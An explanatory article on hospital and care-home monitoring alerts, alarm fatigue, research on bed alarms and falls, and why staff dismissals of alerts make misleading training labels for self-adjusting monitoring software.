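# How staff alert dismissals can teach care monitoring systems to stay quiet

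## What do care monitoring systems detect, and what do staff do with their alerts?

A care monitoring system uses sensors and software to alert staff when a person in their care may need attention. Hospitals, care homes and psychiatric wards use these systems to detect when someone is getting out of bed, has fallen, or has an unsafe breathing rate or oxygen level. Most of the alerts need no action. Staff silence them, leave them unanswered or change the settings. After doing this often enough, they may respond late or not at all to an alert that matters, a problem clinicians call alarm fatigue. Some monitoring software also changes after installation. If staff responses influence those changes, a ward's habit of dismissing alerts could affect which alerts its staff receive.

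Hospitals are expanding their use of these systems. Emory Healthcare (2025), an American hospital group, began with 32 rooms on one floor and planned to reach 1,000 beds that year. Its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detect movements that could lead to a fall. By November 2026 the group had extended the alerts from a pilot unit to five more hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The pilot unit had recorded fewer falls, but the project's design cannot separate the effect of the sensors from that of the new working routines around them. In Sweden, the Västra Götaland Region is installing ceiling sensors for up to 2,400 hospital beds. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, by Siira, Gyberg and colleagues, describes a plan to follow that rollout from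 2026 to 2028.

### Bed exits, falls and vital signs

A bed-exit alert tells staff that a person is leaving the bed or has just left it. *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* (Götz, Eichenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1985 description of a device that tethered the patient to the bed or chair. Many later devices sense weight. The pad in *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* has three panels across the width of the bed. Pressure on the middle panel keeps the alarm quiet, pressure on a side panel starts an intermittent tone, and no pressure sets off a loud one. A floor mat reacts later, when the person's feet reach it. The mat tested in *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) needs about 10 kilograms of weight to trigger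 and covers 1.1 by 0.7 metres of floor, so a patient who climbs out over another side of the bed never touches it.

Radar sensors and cameras work without touching the person. A radar sensor on the ceiling registers movement without forming a picture. An infrared camera shows a person by body heat, and *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* raises the privacy problem that people and their activities remain identifiable in such images. Every sensor has its own limitations. Götz and colleagues report that an infrared system tried in 2021 on a Basel ward for patients with delirium could not reliably detect exits from low beds in their lowest position, and that bright sunlight interfered with it.

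Fall detection systems identify falls that prevention did not stop. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a camera system monitoring people with parkinsonian disorders caught 39 of 74 falls, while the facility's ordinary reporting captured 21.

The simplest rule for vital signs is a fixed limit. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* gives the example of an alarm that sounds when blood oxygen saturation drops below 90%. A score instead combines several measurements. NHS England requires its acute hospitals to use the second National Early Warning Score (NEWS2). *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* describes it as a total between 0 and 20 based on breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness.

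A patient on extra oxygen might breathe 22 times a minute, with a saturation of 93% and a systolic blood pressure of 105. Under the bands in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, the extra oxygen, breathing rate and saturation score 2 points each, and the blood pressure scores 1. If everything else is normal, the total is 7, the level at which NEWS2 calls for an emergency response, even though the saturation is still above the 90% limit. But a patient whose breathing rate is always high may trigger NEWS2 repeatedly without getting any worse, as Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) point out in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

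### From sensor to log

In the Basel ward's radar system, a ceiling sensor sends out 60-gigahertz waves and picks up the reflections. The readings travel over the hospital network to the maker's cloud servers, where a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) separates bed exits from ordinary movement. Such software commonly gives each movement a score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The nurses' smartphones then sound and light up. A nurse may or may not go to the room, and can mark the alert as false in the app. The cloud servers store the time of the alert, and in the trial by Eichenbrenner and colleagues, a separate call system recorded when the nurse entered and left the room.

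Installations differ in how clearly they record alerts. The hospital call system in *Nurses’ Perspectives and Experiences of Using a Bed-Exit Information System* could not distinguish sensor-mat signals from other calls. The system in *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System* labels each signal as a general call, an emergency or a bed exit.

Intensive care monitors keep the most detailed logs. Sowan, Reed and Staggers (2016), in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*, print an extract from a 20-bed cardiac unit. At 0:01:05, the oxygen saturation in bed 9123 was 70%, below that bed's limit of 78%, and the monitor sounded a high-priority alarm. The alarm ended at 0:01:12, and somebody pressed Silence at 0:01:20. At 0:01:44, the same patient's heart-monitoring leads came off. The patient's oxygen may really have dropped, or a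 nurse turning the patient may have knocked the oxygen sensor loose. The extract has no column showing which happened or who pressed the button.

That monitoring system can log 21 types of staff action. The most relevant ones also appear on other equipment under various names. For instance, a hospital bed in Temple University's *Bed Exit System* has a Silence icon on the side rail and a Turn Off button on the footboard. It then displays a reminder to set the alarm again before leaving the room.

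| Staff action | Effect | Typical trace in a log |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge or silence | The current sound stops, for a set time or until the condition ends; new alerts still sound | The time and the word "Silence" |
| Pause all alarms | No alarm sounds for a set period | Pause and resume times; events in between may be missing |
| Switch off an alarm or measurement | That type of alert stops until someone restores it | The time and the name of the alarm; later events may be missing |
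| Change a limit | Future alerts need a higher or lower reading | The time and the new limit |
| Reset a bed alarm | Monitoring resumes | An entry only if the bed reports to a log |
| Do nothing | The alert continues or ends by itself | A start and an end with no action between them |

Rules partly explain the gaps in the right-hand column. The amended international standard for medical alarm systems, IEC (2020), does not require a system to keep a log. If a system keeps one for bedside staff, it must record high- and medium-priority alarms, while recording silences and pauses is recommended but not required. Recording changes to settings is optional in that log. It is required in a second log meant for the hospital's management, but manufacturers do not have to provide that one. The standard also allows a system to stop processing a signal while its alarm is off or paused, and a system that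 does so cannot log what happens during that time. An empty stretch in the log may therefore mean that the patient was stable or that the alarm was disabled. Older entries may also be missing, since the monitors that Sowan and colleagues studied overwrite their oldest entries after 90 days.

Limit changes matter especially because they stay in effect after the alert that prompted them. In the same cardiac unit, the lower limit for oxygen saturation ranged from 50% to 90% across log entries, and Sowan and colleagues call 50% plainly unsafe.

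### True, false and non-actionable alerts

An alert is true if an event the system is meant to detect triggered it, and false if no such event occurred. For example, a bed-exit alert is false if the patient only rolled over. If the patient is walking to the toilet on a nurse's arm, the alert is true, but nobody needs to act on it. Both alerts are non-actionable. IEC defines an alarm as non-actionable if a hypothetical panel of experts would agree that it calls for no action within the time its priority implies, and includes any alarm about a condition staff already know about.

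Two measures of a system's performance are sensitivity, the share of real events that raise an alert, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. A hospital cannot work out either from an ordinary alarm log. In *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*, Poncette, Wunderlich and colleagues (2021) analysed 93 days of logs from a 21-bed unit in Berlin that averaged 152.5 alarms per bed per day. The logs recorded alarms and pauses, but not whether an alarm was true or whether treatment followed, so they could not calculate a positive predictive value.

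### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alerts when the event is rare. If patients on a ward make 20 real attempts to leave bed and 1,000 harmless movements, a system that detects 84% of the attempts but is also set off by 16% of the harmless movements will produce about 17 true alerts and 160 false ones.

- True alerts: 0.84 × 20 = 16.8
- False alerts: 0.16 × 1,000 = 160
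- Positive predictive value: 16.8 ÷ 176.8 = 9.5%

With 20 real attempts among 1,000 harmless movements, about 17 of the 177 alerts are true, and the system misses about three attempts. The 16% false-alert rate is the share of harmless movements that trigger an alert. It is easily misread as the share of alerts that are false, which here is over 90%. That share is high because real attempts are rare, even though the detector works in the ordinary sense. If there were 500 real attempts among the same 1,000 harmless movements, 72% of alerts would be true. To make half of the alerts true with only 20 real attempts, the maker would have to cut the false-alert rate from 16% to about 1.7% without losing any sensitivity.

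Real scores behave the same way. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI* cites a sensitivity of 72% for NEWS2 at a threshold of 5 points, and 86% of observations not followed by an emergency scored below that threshold. Staff still had to evaluate 8.2 patients for each one who had a cardiac arrest, had an unplanned admission to critical care or died within 24 hours. Together, these figures imply that such an event followed only about one observation in 38.

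How many alerts count as true also depends a good deal on which event they are judged against. In the Basel trial, the radar system issued 9,760 bed-exit warnings per 1,000 patient days, against 11.5 falls connected with leaving bed, or roughly 850 warnings per fall. Many of these warnings may have correctly detected a patient leaving bed, but a nurse who is thinking of falls would count hardly any of them as true. Some were not followed by a fall because a nurse arrived in time.

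### Moving a threshold and improving a detector

Raising a threshold makes a system send fewer alerts but miss more real events. Suppose a stricter setting in the imaginary ward cuts the false-alert rate from 16% to 5% and the sensitivity from 84% to 60%. Staff then receive 62 alerts instead of 177, and 12 of the 62 are true. The system misses eight attempts instead of three. A detector that uses richer data or distinguishes the movements better could reduce both false alerts and misses.

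Joshi and colleagues measured both kinds of change in 2,625 patients at a hospital in Wigan, England. They compared NEWS2 at three thresholds with their own model, which has amber and red alert levels.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, 7 or more | 38% | 16% |
| NEWS2, 8 or more | 27% | 19% |
| NEWS2, 9 or more | 18% | 23% |
| New model, amber | 20% | 45% |
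| New model, red | 14% | 60% |

Raising the NEWS2 threshold from 7 to 9 cuts sensitivity by more than half and raises positive predictive value by seven percentage points. The new model's amber alert has about the same sensitivity as NEWS2 at 9 and nearly twice the positive predictive value, so the model is the better detector at that level of sensitivity. But the team used this improvement to limit the number of alerts. A threshold of about 20 on the model's scale would have matched NEWS2 at 7, but they chose 50 for amber and 80 for red, and the amber alert misses four in five deteriorations. They intend the model to run alongside NEWS2, which makes the choice easier to defend. The model's advantage was also smaller over a longer period ending in September 2025, when the amber alert had a sensitivity of 17% and a positive predictive value of 29%.

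It can be hard to tell whether a system has become better at recognizing real events or just more likely to raise an alert. The fall detector in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* caught 16 of 40 falls before an update and 23 of 34 after it. But the published rates imply that false alerts also rose, from about 15 in the 122 days before the update to about 32 in the 145 days after it. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from the system raising alerts more readily, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

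The Basel trial comes closer to showing an improvement in both warnings and falls. Rooms with radar had fewer warnings than rooms with the contact mat (9,760 against 12,255 per 1,000 patient days) and fewer falls related to leaving bed (11.5 against 22.6). However, patients went to whichever room was free rather than being randomised, and the comparison is based on 29 falls in a single ward that had helped develop the radar system.

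### Fixed, updated and self-adjusting systems

The contact mat is a fixed system because the weight that sets it off stays the same for years after installation. An intensive care monitor with adjustable limits is also fixed in this sense, since its limits change only when a person moves them. Automatic calibration makes little difference. The bed in the Temple University guide weighs each new patient but applies the same rule to all of them, sounding the alarm when half of the patient's weight leaves the safe zone.

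Other systems change when the maker releases a new version. The Basel radar system received regular software updates, which improved its detection accuracy without changing its functions, according to Götz and colleagues. Staff nevertheless viewed its false alarms less favourably in 2024 than in 2021, although the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they tested. With periodic updates, a hospital can at least date each version and compare it with others.

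A self-adjusting system changes its own threshold or model using data it gathers on the ward, without a new release from the maker. Siira and colleagues note that developers can update some AI models continuously as data accumulate, but they describe the Swedish ceiling sensors as using predefined alert criteria. In a self-adjusting system, almost any record of staff behaviour could serve as a training signal, meaning the software uses it to change what it does next. Examples include a press of Silence, a false-alarm label in a phone app, a widened limit, and an alert that nobody answered.

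## Why do staff silence and ignore alerts, and when is a quieter system safer?

Most of the staff behaviour that a self-adjusting system could learn from is sensible. A nurse who silences an alert without going to the room has usually judged, correctly, that nothing needs doing. But the same habit can delay the response to an alert that matters, which is a safety reason to send staff fewer alerts. The strength of that reason depends on which alerts are removed and who chooses them.

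### How many alerts reach staff

The largest count comes from the University of California, San Francisco. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored all 2,558,760 alarms from bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, during March 2013. About 85% of the alarms made no sound and appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. The team counted the silent alarms too because nurses notice the text and have to decide whether to respond.

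Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, 93% marked episodes too short to warrant treatment. The hospital had also added to the noise by changing the alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that some patients have all the time, from the manufacturer's default of a silent message to a beep.

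Articles on alarm fatigue often say that intensive care units have up to 350 alarms per bed per day. That number appears to come from one 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which recorded 58,764 alarms, according to the AAMI Foundation's *Using Data to Drive Alarm System Improvement Efforts* (2017). At 350 per bed per day, that total would cover only about 14 beds. KFF Health News' *‘I Feel Like I’m In Jail’* places those beds on a step-down unit, one level below intensive care, and attributes all 350 alarms to the cardiac monitor. One of the hospital's intensive care units averaged 771. Articles usually pair the 350 figure with an estimate from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention.

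Bed-exit alerts are less frequent, at about ten per patient per day in the Basel radar rooms, but someone has to walk to a room to answer each one. Clodfelter's *Improving Alarm Management Practices* describes a 32-bed medical and surgical unit that received over 500 patient calls in a 12-hour shift. Nurses responded to only 15 of them on their smartphones. In an inventory across many units and hospitals, bed-exit alerts were a leading source of such calls. Nurses can also answer a call by going to the bedside, so the low number of smartphone responses doesn't mean that they neglected the other patients.

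In *Mobilisation alarm triggers, response times and utilisation before and after the introduction*, Brusco, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021) report that observers in Melbourne recorded 141 fall alarms, of which 74 (about 52%) were false and 67 were true. A member of staff was already with the patient in 61 cases (43%), but the published summary does not give the number of those that were false alarms. The number of alarms that alerted staff to an unattended patient on the move could therefore be anywhere from 6, if all 61 were true alarms, to 67, if all 61 were false.

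Some fall alarms do much better. The three-panel bed pad tested in *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* sounded 119 times in 328 patient days, or about once every three days per patient, and 68% of its alarms were true. Nurses' scores on a workload questionnaire fell after they began using it. The nurses recorded the true and false alarms themselves, and the study had no comparison ward, but the results suggest that an alarm with few false alerts can lighten nurses' work.

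### Why alerts go unanswered

Staff sometimes leave alerts unanswered because nobody is free to respond. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, interviewed 12 nurses on a 32-bed geriatric ward in Melbourne, where each nurse looked after five patients in the morning and ten at night. A nurse helping one patient in the bathroom would hear another patient's alarm and have to choose between leaving the first patient, who might fall, and ignoring the second, who might already be falling. Nurses who interrupted a medication round to answer an alarm could lose track of which drugs they had already dispensed. On some days there were not enough pagers, so nurses left them at the nurses' station and hoped someone would notice an alert. These problems differ from alarm fatigue, in which staff grow less sensitive to a sound, but a log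 would show the same missing response.

Staff also stop trusting the alarms. One nurse on that ward estimated that the patient was not getting up in about 80% of alarms, and others described alarms that went off when a patient wriggled or breathed. Both nurses and patients switched them off, though the nurses knew they were not supposed to. In laboratory experiments, people exposed to many false alarms also quickly learn to respond slowly or not at all. One pattern psychologists describe is probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms that proved true in the past.

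Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell one alert from another. In the imaginary ward of the previous section, 17 of 177 alerts were true. A nurse who answered 17 alerts at random would reach one or two of the 17 patients who were really getting up. Nurses can do far better if they have other clues, such as knowing the patient or hearing which type of alarm it is. Much of the disagreement about alarm fatigue is about how good those clues are.

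Finally, staff may no longer notice the sound. Drew and colleagues describe a death that became public in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Written guidance seems to improve nurses' responses to alarms only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers observed intensive care nurses before and after giving them such guidance. The nurses silenced, ignored, deactivated or delayed answering 61.1% of alarms without looking into the cause before the guidance, and 53.06% after it.

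On the Basel delirium ward, staff opinion of the radar system worsened even as updates made it more accurate. Götz and colleagues collected 52 questionnaires between 2021 and 2024. The estimated chance of a positive answer was 95.4% when the ward was choosing the system, 73.6% a year later and 86.4% in 2024. Ratings of its false alarms fell by 42 percentage points, the largest drop for any question, while ratings of the alerts on nurses' phones rose by 33 points. Changes on single questions could easily be due to chance.

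The low point in 2022 came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff had to put on protective equipment before entering an isolation room and take it off on leaving. Götz and colleagues suggest that every warning therefore took more effort to answer, although they did not measure workload. If they are right, staff's patience with alerts depends partly on conditions unrelated to whether the alerts are true.

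### Do nurses respond more slowly after many useless alarms?

The most direct evidence is video from a children's hospital, where Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013, using up to six cameras in each patient's room (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). Reviewers, with a physician checking their work, classed an alarm as actionable if it led to an intervention or consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward were non-actionable.

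The team then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in after an alarm that could have signalled something critical and sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
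|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after the heaviest exposure to alarms as after the lightest. On the ward, the typical response was, if anything, quickest for the patients with the most alarms, but the slowest tenth of responses stretched from 25 minutes to over an hour. Ward nurses may have been sorting the alarms, answering some as fast as ever and leaving others for a very long time.

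These figures are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The groups with the heaviest exposure contain only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Bonafide and colleagues also measured exposure by counting earlier alarms from the same patient, so a nurse who had learned that one baby's sensor kept slipping would produce the same result as a nurse whom the noise had made less attentive.

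A larger study by the same group at least partly supports the first explanation. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video on one unit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the median response time, after adjustment, was 10.4 minutes. But for the actionable alarms, the average was under a minute, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. Nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They were slower when family members were in the room, which looks like a reasonable judgement that someone else was watching. They also grew slightly slower with each hour of the shift, which is hard to explain by anything about the patient.

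Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses had done a great job of predicting which alarms would be important, and the slow responses endangered none of the 100 children. This result is reassuring about ordinary days but is weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if slow responses endangered up to about 3% of patients, a sample of 100 could plausibly include no such case.

Nurses on a general paediatric unit also did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they saw no need for further assessment or treatment, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019). It is unclear how much of this is due to alarm fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and have not established how closely it follows the number of alarms.

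### Do more bed alarms mean fewer falls?

Trials have found little evidence that bed alarms prevent many falls, which weakens the case for putting up with their noise. In *Effects of an intervention to increase bed alarm use to prevent falls* (2012), Shorr, Chandler and colleagues studied 16 nursing units in one American hospital over 18 months. They matched the units in pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair to receive training and technical support to use bed alarms more. Alarm use rose to 64 days per 1,000 patient days in those units, against fewer than 2 in the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in their rates of falls, their rates of injuries from falls, or the number of patients whom staff physically restrained.

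The trial tested bed alarms only indirectly, through a campaign to increase their use. Even in units with the campaign, patients had no alarm on about 94% of patient days, so a real benefit to the few who had one might not have shown in the whole unit's fall rate. The trial was also slightly smaller than its design required. In Health Facilities Management's *Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*, Shorr suggests that the alarms may still have a place within a well-developed prevention programme. He blames the result partly on false alarms that taught nurses to ignore the warnings, and partly on alarms that sound when the patient may already be on the floor.

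The delay alone could explain many of the falls that alarms fail to prevent. In the Melbourne observations, staff took an average of 65 seconds to respond when none were already present, and a patient can stand up and fall in much less time. On the geriatric ward that Considine and colleagues studied, an alarm was in place for 137 of the 222 falls in a year. This does not show that alarms are useless, because nurses give them to the patients most likely to fall, but it does show that many falls happen even with an alarm in place.

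Other trials have not settled whether alarms prevent falls. According to *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, a 2018 Cochrane review combined two of them and estimated that alarms multiplied a patient's risk of falling by 0.93. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in risk to a doubling of it. In a later trial of a wearable sensor, somewhat more patients fell while the sensor was in use, but the difference could have been due to chance.

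*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test, a trial of reducing alarm use on 18 Melbourne wards that used bed and chair alarms relatively heavily. Each ward began with its usual practice, then reduced its alarm use in a randomly chosen month. Wards were also randomly assigned either to cut alarm use to below 3% of bed days or to try to stop altogether. Staff could still use an alarm if they judged that a patient's safety required it.

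Before the trial, managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify the expense, staff time and lost sleep. They chose 2 per 1,000 bed days, on wards that turned out to average about 10 falls per 1,000 bed days. Cutting back on alarms would therefore count as acceptable if the results ruled out an increase of more than 2. The results only just met that standard, with an upper confidence limit of 2.00.

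Stopping altogether did not pass. The best estimate was 0.9 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, but the upper limit was 3.68. At that limit, a full 30-bed ward would have about three more falls a month on top of the usual nine. The wards that were supposed to stop had no alarms in use in only 29 of 45 monthly records, so the trial is better evidence about using fewer alarms than about using none. All of the wards used pressure sensors, and a radar or camera system that warned staff earlier might do better.

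### What alarms cost patients

Patients on the wards that eliminated alarms said alarms disturbed their sleep less, but they did not rate their sleep better overall. KFF Health News described a 74-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer who set off her bed alarm by rolling over or reaching for a tissue. It could beep for ten minutes before a nurse came, so she gave up on sleep and watched television. Another patient, a 67-year-old with a collapsed lung, said she felt as if she were in jail because she could not sit up or go to the bathroom without staff coming after her.

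Bed alarms work as a restraint for some patients. Barbara King, a nursing researcher who has interviewed patients about the alarms, told KFF Health News that some patients will not move. Older people who lie still in hospital lose muscle and independence, often permanently, so an alarm that keeps someone in bed may prevent a fall this week but make one more likely later. The Melbourne nurses described a more immediate danger, which was that patients with dementia or delirium panicked at the noise and tried to reach the device to turn it off.

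American policy has both encouraged and discouraged alarms. In 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the country's largest public health insurance programmes, stopped paying hospitals for injuries from falls. The odds that nurses would use a bed alarm then more than doubled. KFF Health News reports that in 2017 CMS began discouraging audible alarms in nursing homes, because an alarm can amount to a restraint when a resident stays still for fear of triggering it. CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023), a checklist for inspectors, has them ask why an alarm is in use and whether the resident has become hesitant or afraid to move. CMS's *State Operations Manual* defines these alarms as devices that emit an audible signal when the resident moves. A sensor that alerts only a nurse's phone does not fit that definition, although a resident who knows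 about it might still feel watched.

There is also a case for alarms, particularly in care homes. Mileski, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, reviewed 28 articles and found reports that alarms help residents with cognitive impairment, make some residents feel safer and bring staff to them more often. The review counts how often these themes appear and does not combine fall rates, so it cannot show how large any benefit is. The objection it found most often was that alarms do not work on their own.

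### What happened when hospitals changed the settings

Johns Hopkins reduced its alarms more slowly. Over about ten months of weekly meetings, its staff reviewed about 300 monitor settings with each unit's nurse and physician leaders. For each alarm they asked, "When this alarm goes off, what do you do?" If the answer was nothing, they usually turned off the sound and left a visual message. The team let units keep particular alarms if they wanted to. On six units, alarms per bed fell by between 24% and 74%. The step-down unit known for its 350 alarms eventually got down to about 40 per patient per day, according to KFF Health News.

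The team asked nearly the same question that a system would learn to answer from a log of dismissals. The difference is that clinicians discussed the answer, knew what each alarm was for and kept most of the information on the screen. Even so, the project's main measure was alarms per bed per day, which cannot show whether a patient came to harm. The hospital also did not know its exact false alarm rate, because its extracted data contained numbers without the underlying waveforms.

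In a children's hospital project that did look for harm, Pater and colleagues reduced initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed day and saw no change in safety outcomes, as summarised in Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026). Philips sells patient monitors and has an interest in such results. The harder problem is that serious emergencies are rare on most wards, so their number can stay the same by luck for a long time after a change makes them more likely.

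### Which kinds of quiet the evidence supports

Making alarms quieter for the patient is the least objectionable option. Sending a bed-exit alert to a phone instead of sounding it at the bedside removes the noise that wakes and frightens people, and staff still receive the alert. The evidence for this is indirect, because Pu and colleagues removed alarms instead of muting them. Frequent phone alerts can also still wear staff out.

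A randomised trial directly supports using bed alarms on fewer patients, provided that nurses can still use one when they think a patient needs it. No such trial yet supports removing them all. What staff do instead also matters. Götz and colleagues mention a 1993 trial of 70 patients in which staff, after repeated false alarms, replaced one patient's alarm with a mechanical restraint, a quieter but clearly worse option.

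Changing default settings is reasonable when clinicians review each type of alarm, leave the event visible somewhere, and track emergencies as well as the number of alarms. A drop in alarms does not justify the change on its own, because turning off the monitors would also reduce alarms.

These studies do not test a system that withholds alerts because staff have stopped answering them, and the Philadelphia video shows why their results do not apply to such a system. Software that suppressed all 11,745 alarms on that unit would have been right 99.6% of the time, but it would also have suppressed the 50 that needed action, which the nurses answered in under a minute on average.

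## What does a dismissed alert tell a learning system?

The nurses in the Philadelphia video were good at predicting which alarms mattered, but software trained on their dismissals may not learn that skill, because the log records only the outcome of their judgement, which is whether somebody pressed a button. The system's designer has to decide what that record means, and the easiest choice is to count a dismissed alert as a false one.

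Machine learning researchers call the answer attached to each training example its label. Dismissals are easy labels to collect because staff produce them all day without extra work, but better labels are scarce. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, a 2025 study of intensive care alarms, found no public dataset or routine process that records whether an alarm led to a medical intervention. Labeling alarms by hand, one at a time, is too slow for large datasets.

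### Seven reasons for one log entry

Suppose a bed-exit alert goes off at 02:14:05 and somebody resets it at 02:14:40. At least seven different stories fit that entry.

| Why staff dismissed the alert | Log entry | What a learner would infer | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert was false | Alert 02:14:05, reset 02:14:40 | Nobody left the bed | The person rolled over, so the inference is correct |
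| The event was real but harmless | Alert 02:14:05, reset 02:14:40 | Nobody left the bed | The person got up and walked safely to the toilet |
| Someone was already there | Alert 02:14:05, reset 02:14:40 | This person can get up without an alert | The person was safe because a nurse was holding their arm |
| Another emergency came first | Alert 02:14:05, reset 02:14:40 | The alert was unimportant | The nurse could not leave another patient |
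| The alert reached the wrong person | Alert 02:14:05, reset 02:14:40 | The alert was not worth acting on | The nurse responsible for this person never saw it |
| Someone pressed the button by habit | Alert 02:14:05, reset 02:14:40 | A member of staff judged the alert false | Nobody considered it |
| Someone skipped the check and recorded it as done | Alert 02:14:05, reset 02:14:40 | A visit confirmed that the person was safe | Nobody went |

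The label "false alert" is correct only in the top row. When the event was harmless or a nurse was already there, the dismissal was sensible but the alert was true, and a system that learns to treat it as false will get worse at recognising people leaving bed. In a Melbourne study of fall alarms, staff were often already with the patient. In the remaining rows, the reset gives no information about the patient.

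Asking staff for a reason is of limited help. On one door alarm for care facilities, staff must select a cause after a reset only if the facility has activated that feature, according to RF Technologies' *SPFSZ24 User Manual*. Prescribing software often asks for a reason when a doctor overrides a warning, or goes ahead despite it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of drug interaction warnings in primary care, the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended", at 44% of 496 overrides. That choice records an intention and doesn't show whether the monitoring happened. Prescribers typed their own explanation in only 18 cases. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate.

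A dismissal also applies to one moment, and the patient's condition can change soon afterwards. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulates a common hospital practice, muting an alert for a set time after it goes off. Patients who eventually developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often had false alerts early on, and muting after those alerts hid the later ones that mattered. With muting, the model's ability to distinguish these patients from the others fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The simulated muting used a timer and involved no learning. A system that learned from an early dismissal could hide important alerts for much longer.

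### What happened when reviewers checked the records

Most research that checks dismissals against patient records concerns prescribing software. These warnings are easier to review than bed-exit alerts because the drug, the dose and the patient's test results stay in the record, whereas there is no record of whether a patient was unsteady when a bed-exit alert sounded.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examines 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Park, Chae and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that physicians often overrode. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse compared each case with the patient's record. Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate, and physicians responded inappropriately to 23 (6%).

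Inappropriate responses were rare, but they could still mislead a system that learns from overrides. Physicians overrode 355 of the alerts, and 340 of those overrides were justified because the alert was irrelevant. A system that counted every override as a false alert would have been correct for about 96% of overrides. But the other 15 overrides were of appropriate alerts, and the sample contained only 28 appropriate alerts. The system would have mislabeled more than half of the alerts it most needed to keep.

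The software's own log was even less useful. Of the 382 alerts, it recorded 200 as overridden and 182 as not overridden, but the share of appropriate alerts was almost the same in both groups, at 7% and 7.7%. Many physicians had removed a prescription after an alert and then ordered the same drug again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, which raised the number of overrides to 355.

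With that correction, about 4% of the overridden alerts were appropriate, compared with 13 of the remaining 27. The physicians' eventual actions were a useful guide to whether an alert was appropriate, but the responses logged when it appeared were almost no help. A log of bed-exit alerts that stops at the reset may have the same weakness. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were appropriate and even less about the responses.

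Results also vary too much between hospitals and types of alert for a designer to apply a standard correction. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For warnings about drug interactions alone, it ranged from 0% to 95%.

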